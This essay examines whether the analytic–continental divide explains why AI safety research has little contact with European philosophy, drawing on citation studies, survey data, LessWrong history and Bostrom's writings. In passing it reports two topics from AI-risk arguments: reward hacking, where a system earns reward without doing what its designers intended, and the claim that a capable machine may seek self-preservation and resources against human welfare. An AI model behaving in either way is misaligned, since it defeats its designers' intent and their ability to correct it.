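# Does the analytic–continental split explain why AI safety and European philosophy have so little contact?

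## What is isolated from what

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. The field grew up in California, Oxford and London. It has had little visible contact with philosophy on the European continent, although many of its founding questions are philosophical, such as what a rational agent would do, whether intelligence brings good values with it, and how much weight people in the distant future deserve. One common explanation, the divide explanation, is that philosophers split into analytic and continental traditions during the twentieth century, and AI safety has little contact with the continental tradition because it belongs to the analytic one. Testing this explanation requires knowing which groups lack contact with each other, and the term "European philosophy" doesn't identify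 them well.

### The field and the circles around it

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, draws the usual boundary between the two fields. AI safety mainly concerns what happens once AI systems become capable enough to rival humanity for control, and therefore existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics mainly concerns harms from present technology, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, loss of privacy and energy use. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend.

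Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, sets out the field's basic argument in two steps. First, engineers can build a machine in the not-too-distant future that is far better than people at the cognitive skills needed to take over the world. Second, unless they carefully give it goals that fit human values, it may acquire very different ones and put them ahead of human welfare. The second step depends on two claims: that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Häggström acknowledges that the first step presupposes a naturalistic worldview and the idea that intelligence is a matter of processing information, two philosophical commitments that not every philosopher shares.

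Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did the most to start the field of AI safety. Yudkowsky, an American writer with no university degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000; it later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher with a doctorate from the London School of Economics, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and ran it until the university closed it in 2024. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety from these two to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues recast the field's concerns as five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. After that paper,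 machine-learning researchers could work on AI safety without taking a position on any of the philosophy behind it.

The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded in the late 2000s. *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* (Reason, 2021) traces the forum's first audience to the blog Overcoming Bias, the Singularity Institute, and transhumanist and futurist mailing lists. Members of the community wrote about probability, decision-making and errors in human reasoning. Much early alignment writing came from this network, often as forum posts rather than journal articles.

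Effective altruism is a movement and donor network whose members try to do the most good per unit of resources. It took shape around 2010, partly among philosophers at Oxford, and made AI risk a priority early. Roytburg and Miller say it heavily influenced the direction of AI safety because its members treat reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. Many people belong to both the movement and the AI safety field, and the social ties between the two are one alternative to the analytic–continental split as an explanation for AI safety's lack of contact with European philosophy.

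### A tradition and a place

Historians usually trace analytic philosophy to the logician Gottlob Frege, to Bertrand Russell, and to the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers who met in the 1920s and 1930s. Its practitioners value logic, careful attention to language and explicit step-by-step argument. It dominates philosophy departments in the English-speaking world.

Outsiders coined the label "continental philosophy" for a family of traditions, most of them French or German. Phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty described the structure of lived experience. Existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about freedom and the individual's situation. Critical theorists, beginning with the Frankfurt School, study how societies dominate their members and how reason can serve domination. Post-structuralists, of whom Michel Foucault and Jacques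 Derrida are the best known, question whether meanings are fixed and whether knowledge is neutral. Philosophers disagree about whether anything unites these traditions or clearly separates them from analytic philosophy.

Both analytic and continental philosophy are practiced in Europe and in America. Analytic philosophy began in good part on the continent, with Frege in Jena and the Vienna Circle, and there are analytic departments there today. American universities have plenty of specialists on Heidegger and Foucault. "European philosophy" can therefore mean the continental tradition, wherever its readers live, or the work of philosophers at institutions on the European continent, whatever their tradition. Somebody who complains that AI safety ignores European philosophy may mean that AI safety researchers in Berkeley don't read Husserl, or that they haven't heard of the philosophers now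 working in Vienna.

### Three gaps

The gap between AI safety and continental philosophy is between traditions, so it separates AI safety from readers of Merleau-Ponty in Chicago as well as in Paris. An explanation has to appeal to something people in the tradition share wherever they work, such as assumptions about mind and reason, a way of writing, or a standard for what counts as an argument. The analytic–continental split fits this gap better than it fits any other.

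The gap between AI safety and philosophers working in Europe involves a different set of people, including, for example, a formal epistemologist in Munich who uses probability theory to study belief and whose papers read much like papers from Pittsburgh. If she has as little contact with AI safety as a Heidegger scholar in her department, the analytic–continental split cannot be the reason. The reason would have to be something that jobs in Europe have in common, such as distance from the Bay Area and Oxford, funding, the language of teaching, or the route to a permanent post.

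AI safety may also have little contact with academic philosophy in general, including at Princeton and Sydney. The analytic–continental split would not explain this gap, since most of the philosophers in question are analytic, and neither would geography. A better explanation may lie in AI safety itself. Its members publish on forums and at computer science conferences, and some of its founders thought that professional philosophers had little to teach them.

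The table sets out what each of these would lead one to expect, for four groups of philosophers.

| Philosophers | If tradition is the barrier | If location is the barrier | If the barrier is academic philosophy as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic, English-speaking countries | Contact | Contact | Little contact |
| Analytic, continental Europe | Contact | Little contact | Little contact |
| Continental, English-speaking countries | Little contact | Contact | Little contact |
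| Continental, continental Europe | Little contact | Little contact | Little contact |

The bottom row is the same in every column, so examples from it are compatible with every explanation. Most complaints about the missing contact rely on such examples, such as the fact that nobody at an AI safety institute cites the French post-structuralists. A case for the divide explanation needs evidence from the middle rows, about analytic philosophers in Europe and continental philosophers in America or Britain.

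"Isolation" can mean that two groups don't cite one another, write together, hire one another's members, or argue with one another. Groups can be isolated in one of these ways but not in another. A company may employ a dozen philosophers, for example, while its research papers cite none. Counts of contact also need a baseline, because a small field will have few links with most other fields whatever its members think of them.

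### What researchers have counted

The best numbers available concern a neighbouring gap, between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller gathered the 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing; three specialise in ethics or security. They filtered the papers with hand-made keyword lists, 114 terms for safety and 102 for ethics, then had a language model judge whether each remaining paper belonged. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed the 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. They then built a network of co-authors, keeping the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

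In this network, 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same camp. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborating with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers did 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels or rewired the links at random, they very rarely got figures as high.

The three percentages agree to the decimal if the calculation includes only two camps, with nobody in between. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) had a mixed publication record. The calculation seems to have left these people out or assigned each of them to a side. If so, the headline figure of 83.1% describes the distance between the two ends of a population whose largest group is in the middle.

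Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the camps is fragile because it runs through a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors sat on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few very prolific authors link everyone else, and little of it comes from the division between the fields. Their figures on distance are better evidence of a real but moderate separation. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach one another, compared with 21.5% under random labelling.

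Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what the two fields write about, whereas Roytburg and Miller studied who writes with whom. For ethics, they took the full proceedings of the field's two main conferences, 1,770 papers. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference, so they combined an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, 1,780 in total. They worked from titles and abstracts. They used software to compare the vocabulary of the two collections, and then one author labelled every paper by hand with up to three of the risks and remedies it dealt with.

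Characteristic terms in the ethics papers include disparity, injustice and facial recognition, while those in the safety papers include catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and out-of-distribution errors (failures on inputs unlike the training data). Ethics papers often use methods that involve the people an AI system affects, and safety papers almost never do. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The two fields' abstracts have grown more alike over the years, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers more than the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of this convergence may come from researchers using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

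AI safety and AI ethics researchers write about increasingly similar things but still mostly write with their own side. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". If the same were true of AI safety and European philosophy, it would count against the analytic–continental explanation, which is an intellectual one. The analogy is loose, however. Safety and ethics researchers attend some of the same conferences and quarrel in public over attention and money. Häggström reports that the calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. Philosophers in Freiburg and alignment researchers in Berkeley don't share conferences or compete for the same attention and money.

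Neither study has the data to measure contact between AI safety and European philosophy. Roytburg and Miller included no philosophy journals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that their ethics collection omits venues for the philosophy of AI, and they deliberately leave the study of the communities and their worldviews to sociologists and anthropologists. Roytburg and Miller do describe AI ethics as drawing partly on critical theory, a continental tradition, so some of the distance between safety and ethics might reflect the analytic–continental split. But that explanation isn't necessary, since a paper on fairness metrics and a paper on backdoor attacks already differ in subject matter.

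### Nearer to a direct measure

Bibliometric studies have used citations to measure contact between philosophy and other disciplines. Petrovich and Viola (2024), in *Mapping the philosophy and neuroscience nexus through citation analysis*, set out to measure it between philosophy and neuroscience as a whole, where earlier studies had looked only at particular points of contact. Claveau, Hamel-Mottiez and colleagues, in *Evidence for estrangement between philosophy of economics and economics*, found that the share of the *Journal of Economic Methodology*'s citations that went to economics fell between 1994 and 2021.

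The same method would work for AI safety. A researcher would list the philosophers cited in a collection of safety papers and sort them twice, once by tradition and once by the country of their employer. This would fill in the four rows of the table above. The researcher would also need to count the philosophers who cite safety papers, because one field can neglect the other without being neglected in return. One obstacle is that much early alignment writing consists of blog posts, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left these posts out because they usually lack usable publication data. Another is deciding which tradition a philosopher belongs to.

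The closest existing figures cover AI research as a whole. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* uses a large database of academic papers to trace references from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers cited philosophy heavily, along with geography and art, while later researchers cite mathematics and computer science most. If machine-learning researchers kept these later citation habits when they took up AI safety, the field would cite little philosophy of any kind, and the analytic–continental split would not explain why. This is an inference from AI research as a whole, and AI safety may well be an exception because philosophers were among its founders.

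In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four much-cited papers on technical alignment, most of them about training AI systems with human feedback. They gathered 576 papers that cited these four and closely read the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Most of the 94 never define "values" and rely instead on preferences, typically a person's choice between two outputs. Smart and colleagues trace this to economics, where theorists infer what people want from what they choose. They scored the papers using questions that drew on anthropology and on work by two American philosophers, Christine Korsgaard and Sally Haslanger. So the literature that these alignment papers pass over includes philosophy from Harvard and MIT. The sample leans towards engineering because all four starting papers are technical, and the study covers the use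 of philosophical ideas rather than contact with philosophers.

Philosophy is present within AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field's papers, has a category for purely philosophical research, with topics that include value alignment and the legal personhood of AI systems. AI companies also employ philosophers. Daily Nous, a news site for professional philosophers, published an informal list, *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026). It names four philosophers at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind, including Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the co-author of the literature map. A July 2026 update added Harvey Lederman of the University of Texas, who was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. These close ties have caused unease. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* discusses an open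 letter in which more than 150 signatories asked philosophy journals to make authors disclose their links with the AI industry.

The list does not record anyone's tradition, and since its compilers and readers move mainly in English-speaking philosophy, it probably misses people elsewhere. Two of the names that readers added do have a continental connection. One is a Microsoft manager writing a dissertation on phenomenology and AI, and the other is Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, who took his doctorate in Frankfurt. Neither works in AI safety as the field defines it. The list suggests that the gap between AI safety and academic philosophy in general has narrowed, at least in jobs, and that the people who made the move came mostly from English-speaking departments. The analytic–continental split would lead us to expect this, but so would companies in San Francisco and London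 simply hiring from the universities they knew.

### LessWrong and the professional philosophers

The early rationalists were not much interested in professional philosophers of any school. The clearest record is a March 2011 LessWrong post, *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, by Luke Muehlhauser, who became head of the Singularity Institute later that year. He wrote it to correct his fellow members, arguing that LessWrong was largely a philosophy blog, despite Yudkowsky's distaste for mainstream philosophy, and that its standard positions had been standard among followers of the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine for half a century.

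Quine held that philosophy is continuous with science and is bad philosophy where it is not. He was a reductionist, he denied that philosophers have any privileged source of insight, and he wanted the theory of knowledge to become a branch of psychology. Muehlhauser matched these views one by one with Yudkowsky's and listed Quine's view of postmodernism as sophistry as another point of agreement.

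That remark is the only one in the post aimed at anything continental. Muehlhauser's main target was analytic philosophy. He complained that most philosophers still worked by conceptual analysis, in which one proposes a definition of knowledge or justice, another thinks up a case that the definition gets wrong, and both treat their intuitions about the case as evidence. Psychologists had shown that human concepts seldom have tidy definitions and that intuitions about reasoning are often mistaken, so the procedure looked hopeless to him. Even his defence of philosophy was lukewarm. He advised most readers to skip Quine and learn statistics, AI and cognitive science instead, and he called his next post "Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline".

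In the comments, Yudkowsky denied that LessWrong was "a branch from the mighty tree of mainstream philosophy". He wrote that he had invented his positions himself when he needed them for the theory of Friendly AI (his early name for what became alignment), and had searched afterwards for the closest existing positions in philosophy. Those he found, such as "moral functionalism" and "analytic descriptivism", were never quite right for his purpose, and he thought some ideas were easier to reinvent than to look up and modify. Another commenter pointed out that two analytic philosophers, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, had started the academic debate about these ideas, and asked what exactly was wrong with their versions.

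When members of LessWrong argued about their intellectual ancestry, every serious candidate was analytic or a forerunner of analytic philosophy: Quine, the Vienna Circle's Rudolf Carnap, or further back David Hume. The early forum's ideas were plainly on the analytic side, which fits the divide explanation. But the forum also kept its distance from analytic philosophers. Shared assumptions did not lead to citation or collaboration even where they were strongest, so a lack of them cannot be the whole reason the forum had no contact with continental philosophers.

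How far LessWrong was from academic philosophy is debatable. Critics charged that it had "badly reinvented" much of analytic philosophy, and in 2020 Reason offered bounties to anyone who could find clear precedents in the academic literature for ideas that Yudkowsky or the blogger Scott Alexander had presented as their own. Jon Livengood, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, read the forum as a graduate student in Pittsburgh and remembers finding it hard to distinguish from the talk of bright philosophy students who had decent ideas but lacked the professional vocabulary. He saw a house style, but no set of theses that academics would fail to recognise as philosophy.

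Livengood had trained in a department of history and philosophy of science, where colleagues used mathematical and empirical tools on narrow problems, and he thought LessWrong belonged with them. On this view, Yudkowsky's complaints applied to part of the profession, but not to the part that most resembled him. When asked whether the same style had a following in Europe, Livengood named the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich.

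All this evidence comes from one forum, mostly from 2011 posts by one founder and one of his allies. Bostrom was an academic philosopher throughout, and many of today's AI safety researchers have never read those posts. The attitude matters mainly for the early years, when the field was small enough for a few people's reading habits to determine which works it cited.

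## The case that the analytic–continental split explains the isolation

The divide explanation is easier to test once its steps are written out. It rests on three premises:

1. The founding texts of AI safety came from writers with analytic training or analytic habits of mind, who argued in terms of expected value, decision theory and utilitarian population ethics.
2. Philosophers in the continental tradition neither read nor publish work in that idiom.
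3. Philosophy in Europe is mainly continental.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that AI safety and European philosophy do not meet.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Decision theorists study how an agent ought to choose, given such values and probabilities. Population ethics deals with choices that affect how many people will exist. Total utilitarians, who hold the simplest view in that field, rank populations by the sum of everyone's well-being. On their view, a trillion people with one unit of well-being each are better than ten billion with eighty units each. Philosophers call results of this kind the Repugnant Conclusion, and many reject total utilitarianism because of them.

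A defender of the divide explanation can grant that continental philosophers understand this arithmetic but argue that they disagree with analytic philosophers about what must happen before anyone calculates. An analytic writer will typically stipulate what a term means, assign values and probabilities, and see what follows. Somebody trained on Heidegger or Foucault is more likely to ask where the term came from, who is assigning the values, and what their position keeps them from noticing. Neither has much reason to cite the other, because the continental reader thinks the analytic writer has skipped the philosophy, while the analytic reader thinks the continental writer never gets to the argument.

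### Bostrom's training and his texts

Of the field's two main founders, Bostrom fits the first premise better. According to his *CV*, before his London doctorate he took a first degree at Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence, took a master's at Stockholm in philosophy and physics, and wrote a thesis in computational neuroscience at King's College London. At Stockholm he studied Quine, whose views Muehlhauser later likened to Yudkowsky's. The University of Oxford's *Professor Nick Bostrom* page describes him as the highest-ranked analytic philosopher on *Prospect* magazine's 2014 list of world thinkers, and lists the implications of consequentialism for global strategy among his main subjects. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, and utilitarians are consequentialists who measure outcomes in well-being.

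Three of his works show the style. In a 2002 paper he introduced the term "existential risk". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severely, and reserved the term for those that are both global and terminal. He then proposed, as a rule of thumb for policy, maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom asked how much humanity loses for each year that it delays settling other star systems. For a total utilitarian the loss is enormous, because so many people could live there. But he argued that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed. Suppose that a settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point would then gain one percent of that future's value in expectation,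 which is as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. The exact figures hardly matter, because realistic delays last years or decades and the future could last billions of years.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applied similar reasoning to machines. He treated a superintelligent system much as decision theorists treat a rational agent, as something that has final goals and chooses the most effective means to them. The field's basic argument depends on two claims about the goals of such agents. Analytic philosophers will have encountered all these tools as students, whether or not they accept the conclusions.

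Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, complicates this picture by tracing the ideas to a source outside academic philosophy. The talk, by a philosopher at the New School and Oxford, attacks AI companies and longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's far future should be a top moral priority. On her account, Bostrom joined an email list run by the Extropians when he was a graduate student, and Yudkowsky was on the same list. The Extropians were transhumanists, who expected genetic engineering, AI and nanotechnology to free people from disease, ageing and the limits of their intelligence. In 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and began to restate transhumanist ideas for analytic philosophers. His 2002 paper included humanity's potential to become posthuman in what existential risks threaten.

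Crary tries to discredit longtermism through its origins, which is a poor way to refute an argument, but the memberships and dates she gives don't depend on her conclusion. If she is right, the analytic style explains how these ideas gained attention at Oxford but not where they came from. The first premise still holds, since academic readers did meet the founding arguments in analytic form. But two founders were also connected through a mailing list, and that personal connection supports a rival explanation.

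Bostrom also told Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that in his early years he read Schopenhauer and Nietzsche, a forerunner of existentialism, in German and thought both excellent writers. He could therefore read the language and knew some of the books, but he still wrote about humanity's future in terms of expected value. This slightly favours the divide explanation, though a teenager's reading is weak evidence about the habits of a field.

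### What the PhilPapers surveys measured

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers survey, a multiple-choice poll of professional philosophers' views, in 2009 and again in 2020. Hanna reports in *The Analytic-Continental Divide, and How to Transcend It* that roughly 80% of respondents identified as analytic both times. In 2020, 1,430 of the 1,785 respondents identified as analytic and 113 as continental, while 169 chose another tradition and 73 did not answer.

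The survey does not show that 80% of the world's philosophers are analytic, because its sample favoured those who publish in English. In the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the organisers invited all regular staff in philosophy departments above a minimum size. Elsewhere, they invited only people who had published in English, and only from departments with at least four such people.

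Of the 7,685 people invited to take the PhilPapers survey, 23% finished it, and the questions probably put some people off. The organisers included no questions from non-analytic traditions because they could find none that enough respondents would know and that suited multiple choice. PhilPapers concedes that the survey is biased towards analytic philosophy. *where the light is better*, an essay on the survey in the magazine The Point, quotes the organisers as saying that respondents from non-analytic traditions often felt "somewhat alienated by the questions". Specialists in particular philosophical traditions, including continental philosophy, were only about half as common among respondents as among the people invited. Doubling the continental share to allow for this would raise it from 6% to about 13%, but that would still leave out anyone who doesn't publish in English.

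Within these limits, the survey can show what analytic philosophers have in common. Most do not share the consequentialism of "Astronomical Waste". In 2020, 31% of respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, compared with 37% for virtue ethics and 32% for deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the outcome. (People could choose more than one.) Most do not share the transhumanists' hopes for digital life either. Asked about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, 54% said the person would die and 28% said the person would survive.

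The divide explanation is more plausible if it says that analytic philosophers share AI safety's way of arguing, and leaves open whether they accept its conclusions. Hanna, a Kantian who thinks analytic philosophy has been a disaster, argues that it is also united by a set of doctrines, including physicalism about the mind and the view that rational thought is a kind of computation. If he were right, the split would be partly about the foundations of AI safety, because the claim that engineers can build a superhuman intelligence presupposes something close to these doctrines, as Häggström acknowledges. But only 52% of those who answered the survey's question about the mind accepted or leaned towards physicalism. Even if all of them were analytic philosophers, at least a third of the analytic respondents did not share the view, which is too many to be the minor anomalies Hanna allows for.

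Continental specialists do differ from other respondents as the second premise would suggest. They were less likely to count formal methods among the most useful in philosophy (a correlation of −0.15), to believe that science describes the world as it is (−0.18), and to prefer reconstructing a past philosopher's arguments in modern terms over reading them in historical context (−0.20). These correlations look weak partly because there were so few continental specialists, and a small group can't produce a large correlation even when its members differ a good deal from everyone else. The continental specialists who agreed to fill in an analytic questionnaire also probably differ less from analytic philosophers than those who refused.

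### Schuster and Woods on the word "existential"

Opinions about method are only indirect evidence about what people read. Schuster and Woods provide more direct evidence in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, because they write from the continental side and have read Bostrom. They complain that they have not found a single interview or essay in which anyone in the field of existential risk discusses what "existential" means. Writers in the field use the word simply to describe a threat to the whole of human existence.

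Schuster and Woods consider the history of the word "existential" relevant to the subject. Existential philosophers begin from a particular person who has a body and knows they will die, and they hold that no outside description can fully capture that person's experience. Several of them wrote about extinction. Kierkegaard opened *Fear and Trembling* (1843) with generations passing like leaves in a forest, and asked how life could be anything but empty if oblivion swallowed them all. Nietzsche began an 1873 essay with a fable about clever animals who invent knowledge on a distant star and die when it cools. Both concluded that the individual's life still mattered, Kierkegaard because of faith and Nietzsche because of what a person could make of himself.

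Heidegger added that to be human is already to care about one's own possibilities and about others, rather than to start out as a detached observer who later comes to value things. Schuster and Woods prefer the starting point of Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon to Heidegger's. Beauvoir and Fanon wrote about what it is like to live as a woman or as a Black man in a society that treats one as inferior.

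In existential thought, mortality is a condition under which anything comes to matter to a person. Bostrom treats it as a problem that a posthuman future might solve. Schuster and Woods object that his posthuman apparently enjoys everything existential thought has to offer without the burden of the existential condition. They also conclude that reducing existential risk makes sense only in concrete situations of suffering, such as colonialism, racism and economic oppression. They admit that existential thought alone will not stop a catastrophe, but think practices of care have helped people survive past ones.

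They argue that the old rift between the traditions does not explain the omission away, because one would expect an explicitly interdisciplinary field to discuss the different senses of its central concept.

The best defence of the divide explanation is that the divide may be the real reason scholars of existential risk didn't do what Schuster and Woods say they should have done, even if it was a bad reason. The field's interdisciplinary character also supports this explanation. Bostrom moved easily between philosophy, physics, neuroscience and economics, so disciplinary boundaries evidently didn't stop him. If he and his colleagues borrowed from economists but not from Kierkegaard, the boundary between traditions looks harder to cross than the boundary between departments.

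The complaint itself also illustrates the split. An analytic philosopher who defines "existential risk" at the start of a paper thinks that the definition settles the term's meaning and that the term's history is irrelevant. Schuster and Woods think that a concept brings its history with it. Each would find the other's method slightly beside the point, as we would expect if the split explains the isolation.

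This reply is good, but Schuster and Woods still weaken the second premise. They work within the continental tradition, and they have read existential-risk authors closely enough to write a book about them. The claim that continental philosophers don't read this work is therefore too strong, and it would be safer to say that they seldom read it and don't write in its idiom. Schuster and Woods also describe neglect in the other direction, with existential-risk authors ignoring the existentialists, so a complete version of the explanation would need to say that each side ignores the other. The early history of LessWrong makes the existential-risk side's neglect harder to attribute to the split. Its members ignored much of analytic philosophy as well, so their silence about Kierkegaard may reflect a general lack of interest in what philosophers had written.

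Schuster and Woods report what they found in their own reading and do not claim to have searched the field systematically. A citation count would show whether the silence is as complete as they say.

### From a tradition to a place

The premise that philosophy in Europe is mainly continental is the weakest of the three. The other two are about people in a tradition, wherever they work, while the conclusion is about "European philosophy", which can mean either that tradition or philosophy done in Europe. If it means the tradition, the third premise is true by definition and adds nothing. If it means philosophy done in Europe, the premise is a claim about numbers and needs a count to support it. The word "continental" makes it easy to switch meanings partway through the argument.

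The PhilPapers survey can't provide the count. The largest groups of respondents working on the European mainland were in Germany (56), Sweden (34), the Netherlands (34), Italy (24) and Spain (23). Only ten worked in France, where most of the famous post-structuralists taught, the same number as in Denmark. We can learn almost nothing about the rest of French philosophy from ten people who publish in English.

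Among the survey's respondents, working in Europe is a poor stand-in for being continental, because the two go with different opinions. Respondents working in Europe are less likely to regard race as socially constructed (−0.20) and to think human genetic engineering (−0.15) or capital punishment (−0.14) permissible, and these are among the strongest correlations with working there. Views on formal methods, physicalism and scientific realism, which set continental specialists apart, are not among the strongest correlations. So philosophers in Europe who publish in English look much like their colleagues elsewhere on the questions that matter to the divide explanation. The survey doesn't show whether this is true of those who publish only in other languages, who may be the majority in some countries.

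The premise also seems to have become less true over time. Hanna quotes Michael Beaney, the editor of a standard handbook on the history of analytic philosophy, who wrote in 2013 that its influence outside the English-speaking world had grown steadily for two decades. Beaney may be partial to the tradition, but Hanna, who loathes its dominance, agrees that it now extends worldwide. Neither gives figures for Europe. If they are right, though, analytic philosophy was spreading on the continent while AI safety was forming. If the divide explains the isolation from philosophers in Europe, that isolation should have shrunk as analytic departments multiplied.

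Hanna argues that the split hardened only after 1945, partly through Cold War politics and partly through a struggle for control of the major philosophy departments in Britain and America. If so, academic hiring helped shape the two traditions, and the split cannot be treated as an explanation wholly separate from hiring.

A narrower argument doesn't need the premise about Europe. AI safety's founders wrote in a style that continental philosophers seldom use and often distrust, so the two groups have little contact. If so, the gap in each European country should be partial, and only as large as the continental share of its philosophy departments.

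### Three predictions that can fail

The narrower argument is worth keeping only if evidence could count against it. Any test would have to assume that the labels "analytic" and "continental" are clear enough to sort philosophers reliably, and they may not be.

The first prediction is that analytic philosophers working on the European mainland should have about as much contact with AI safety as analytic philosophers in the same specialisms in, say, Ohio or Queensland. They should cite its papers, be cited in them, write with its researchers and take jobs in its organisations about as often. The comparison should leave out Oxford and the Bay Area, because philosophers there have advantages unrelated to tradition.

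If the split explains the isolation, continental philosophers in English-speaking countries should also have little contact with AI safety. They write in the same language as its researchers, and some teach on the same campuses, so they face few of the practical obstacles. The prediction is about how often contact happens, so one critical book by scholars steeped in existentialism does not refute it. It would be wrong if continental philosophers regularly joined the field's projects and safety researchers regularly answered their criticisms.

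The third prediction is that the gap should persist among philosophers who all publish in English, can apply for the same grants and have met people in AI safety, and who differ only in tradition. If the continental philosophers in this group are still much less involved, the split itself explains part of the gap. If the difference disappears, the gap was due to language, money and acquaintance rather than tradition. This is the hardest prediction to test, because the four factors tend to occur together. A philosopher trained on Derrida is also more likely to have studied in French and less likely to know anyone at an AI company. Individuals who break the pattern, such as the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, are therefore more useful as evidence than their small number suggests.

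## Whether the distinction is clear enough to explain anything

Testing whether the split explains the lack of contact requires sorting philosophers into analytic and continental. People have drawn the line by geography, doctrine, style, use of argument, intellectual ancestry and the way the profession is organised. A useful definition should put Gottlob Frege and the Vienna Circle on the analytic side and Edmund Husserl on the continental side, since almost everyone puts them there. It should also sort them by a feature that could explain why one side has more to do with AI safety than the other.

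### Places and doctrines

Frege and the Vienna Circle belong to the analytic tradition, but they worked in continental Europe. d'Agostini (2022), in *Is there still (if there has been at all) an analytic-continental divide?*, quotes the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared the analytic–continental distinction to dividing cars into front-wheel drive and Japanese. She traces the odd label to the period after the Nazis took power, when the founders of what became analytic philosophy left for Britain and America. The word "continental" was later applied to the kinds of philosophy that remained. The label therefore reflects the emigration of the 1930s and is a poor guide to where philosophers work now.

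In *The Emergence of the Concept of the Analytic Tradition*, Conant points out that anyone who says analytic philosophy flourished in Britain and not in France must already have some way of recognising it other than by geography. He also explains why continental philosophy is so hard to define. He argues that analytic philosophers used the term as a garbage bin for any philosophy after Kant that did not look analytic to them. Nothing in these philosophies themselves unites them, so understanding why they are grouped together requires knowing what analytic philosophers cared about. This is a problem for using the split to explain the lack of contact with AI safety, because that explanation relies on something continental philosophers have in common. If Conant is right, they may have little in common beyond being rejected by analytic philosophers.

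Some philosophers have looked for a shared doctrine instead. The best-known proposal is Michael Dummett's, which Babich discusses in *On the Analytic-Continental Divide in Philosophy*. Dummett held that analytic philosophers believe a philosophical account of thought can be given through an account of language, and that a complete one can be given only in this way. This fits Frege, as Dummett reads him, and most of the Vienna Circle. But it leaves out John Rawls, the most influential analytic political philosopher of the last century, who wrote about justice and offered no theory of language. Babich adds that Heidegger also defined philosophy in terms of thought and language.

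Shared doctrines don't define analytic philosophy any better, because they have changed too often. Conant describes three periods in which leading analytic philosophers thought their method had established a particular view. G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell thought it had refuted idealism. Rudolf Carnap thought it supported empiricism about everything except logic and mathematics. Many analytic philosophers today think it commits them to scientific naturalism, the view that science describes everything there is. In each period, other analytic philosophers rejected the view. Tim Crane, a philosopher at Central European University, lists some typical positions in *Bloodless Pedantry*, his 2025 essay for The Ideas Letter, among them empiricism about knowledge and liberalism in politics. For ethics he gives no typical position and says only that the debate over consequentialism dominates the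 field. The PhilPapers figures on physicalism and consequentialism also suggest that analytic philosophers share questions more than answers.

### Style, and a test from LessWrong

Conant thinks that being an analytic philosopher depends more on how one does philosophy than on what one concludes, and most philosophers who defend the distinction now say something similar. d'Agostini gives the fullest list of differences in style. Analytic philosophers address their colleagues, as scientists do, in short papers on well-defined problems, with examples and explicit arguments. Continental philosophers write books on large themes such as the end of modernity, hope to reach everyone, and often connect ideas by association. Philosophy Now's *Analytic versus Continental Philosophy* quotes Hans-Johann Glock's similar description of analytic philosophy as using specific techniques on discrete problems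 and getting definite results.

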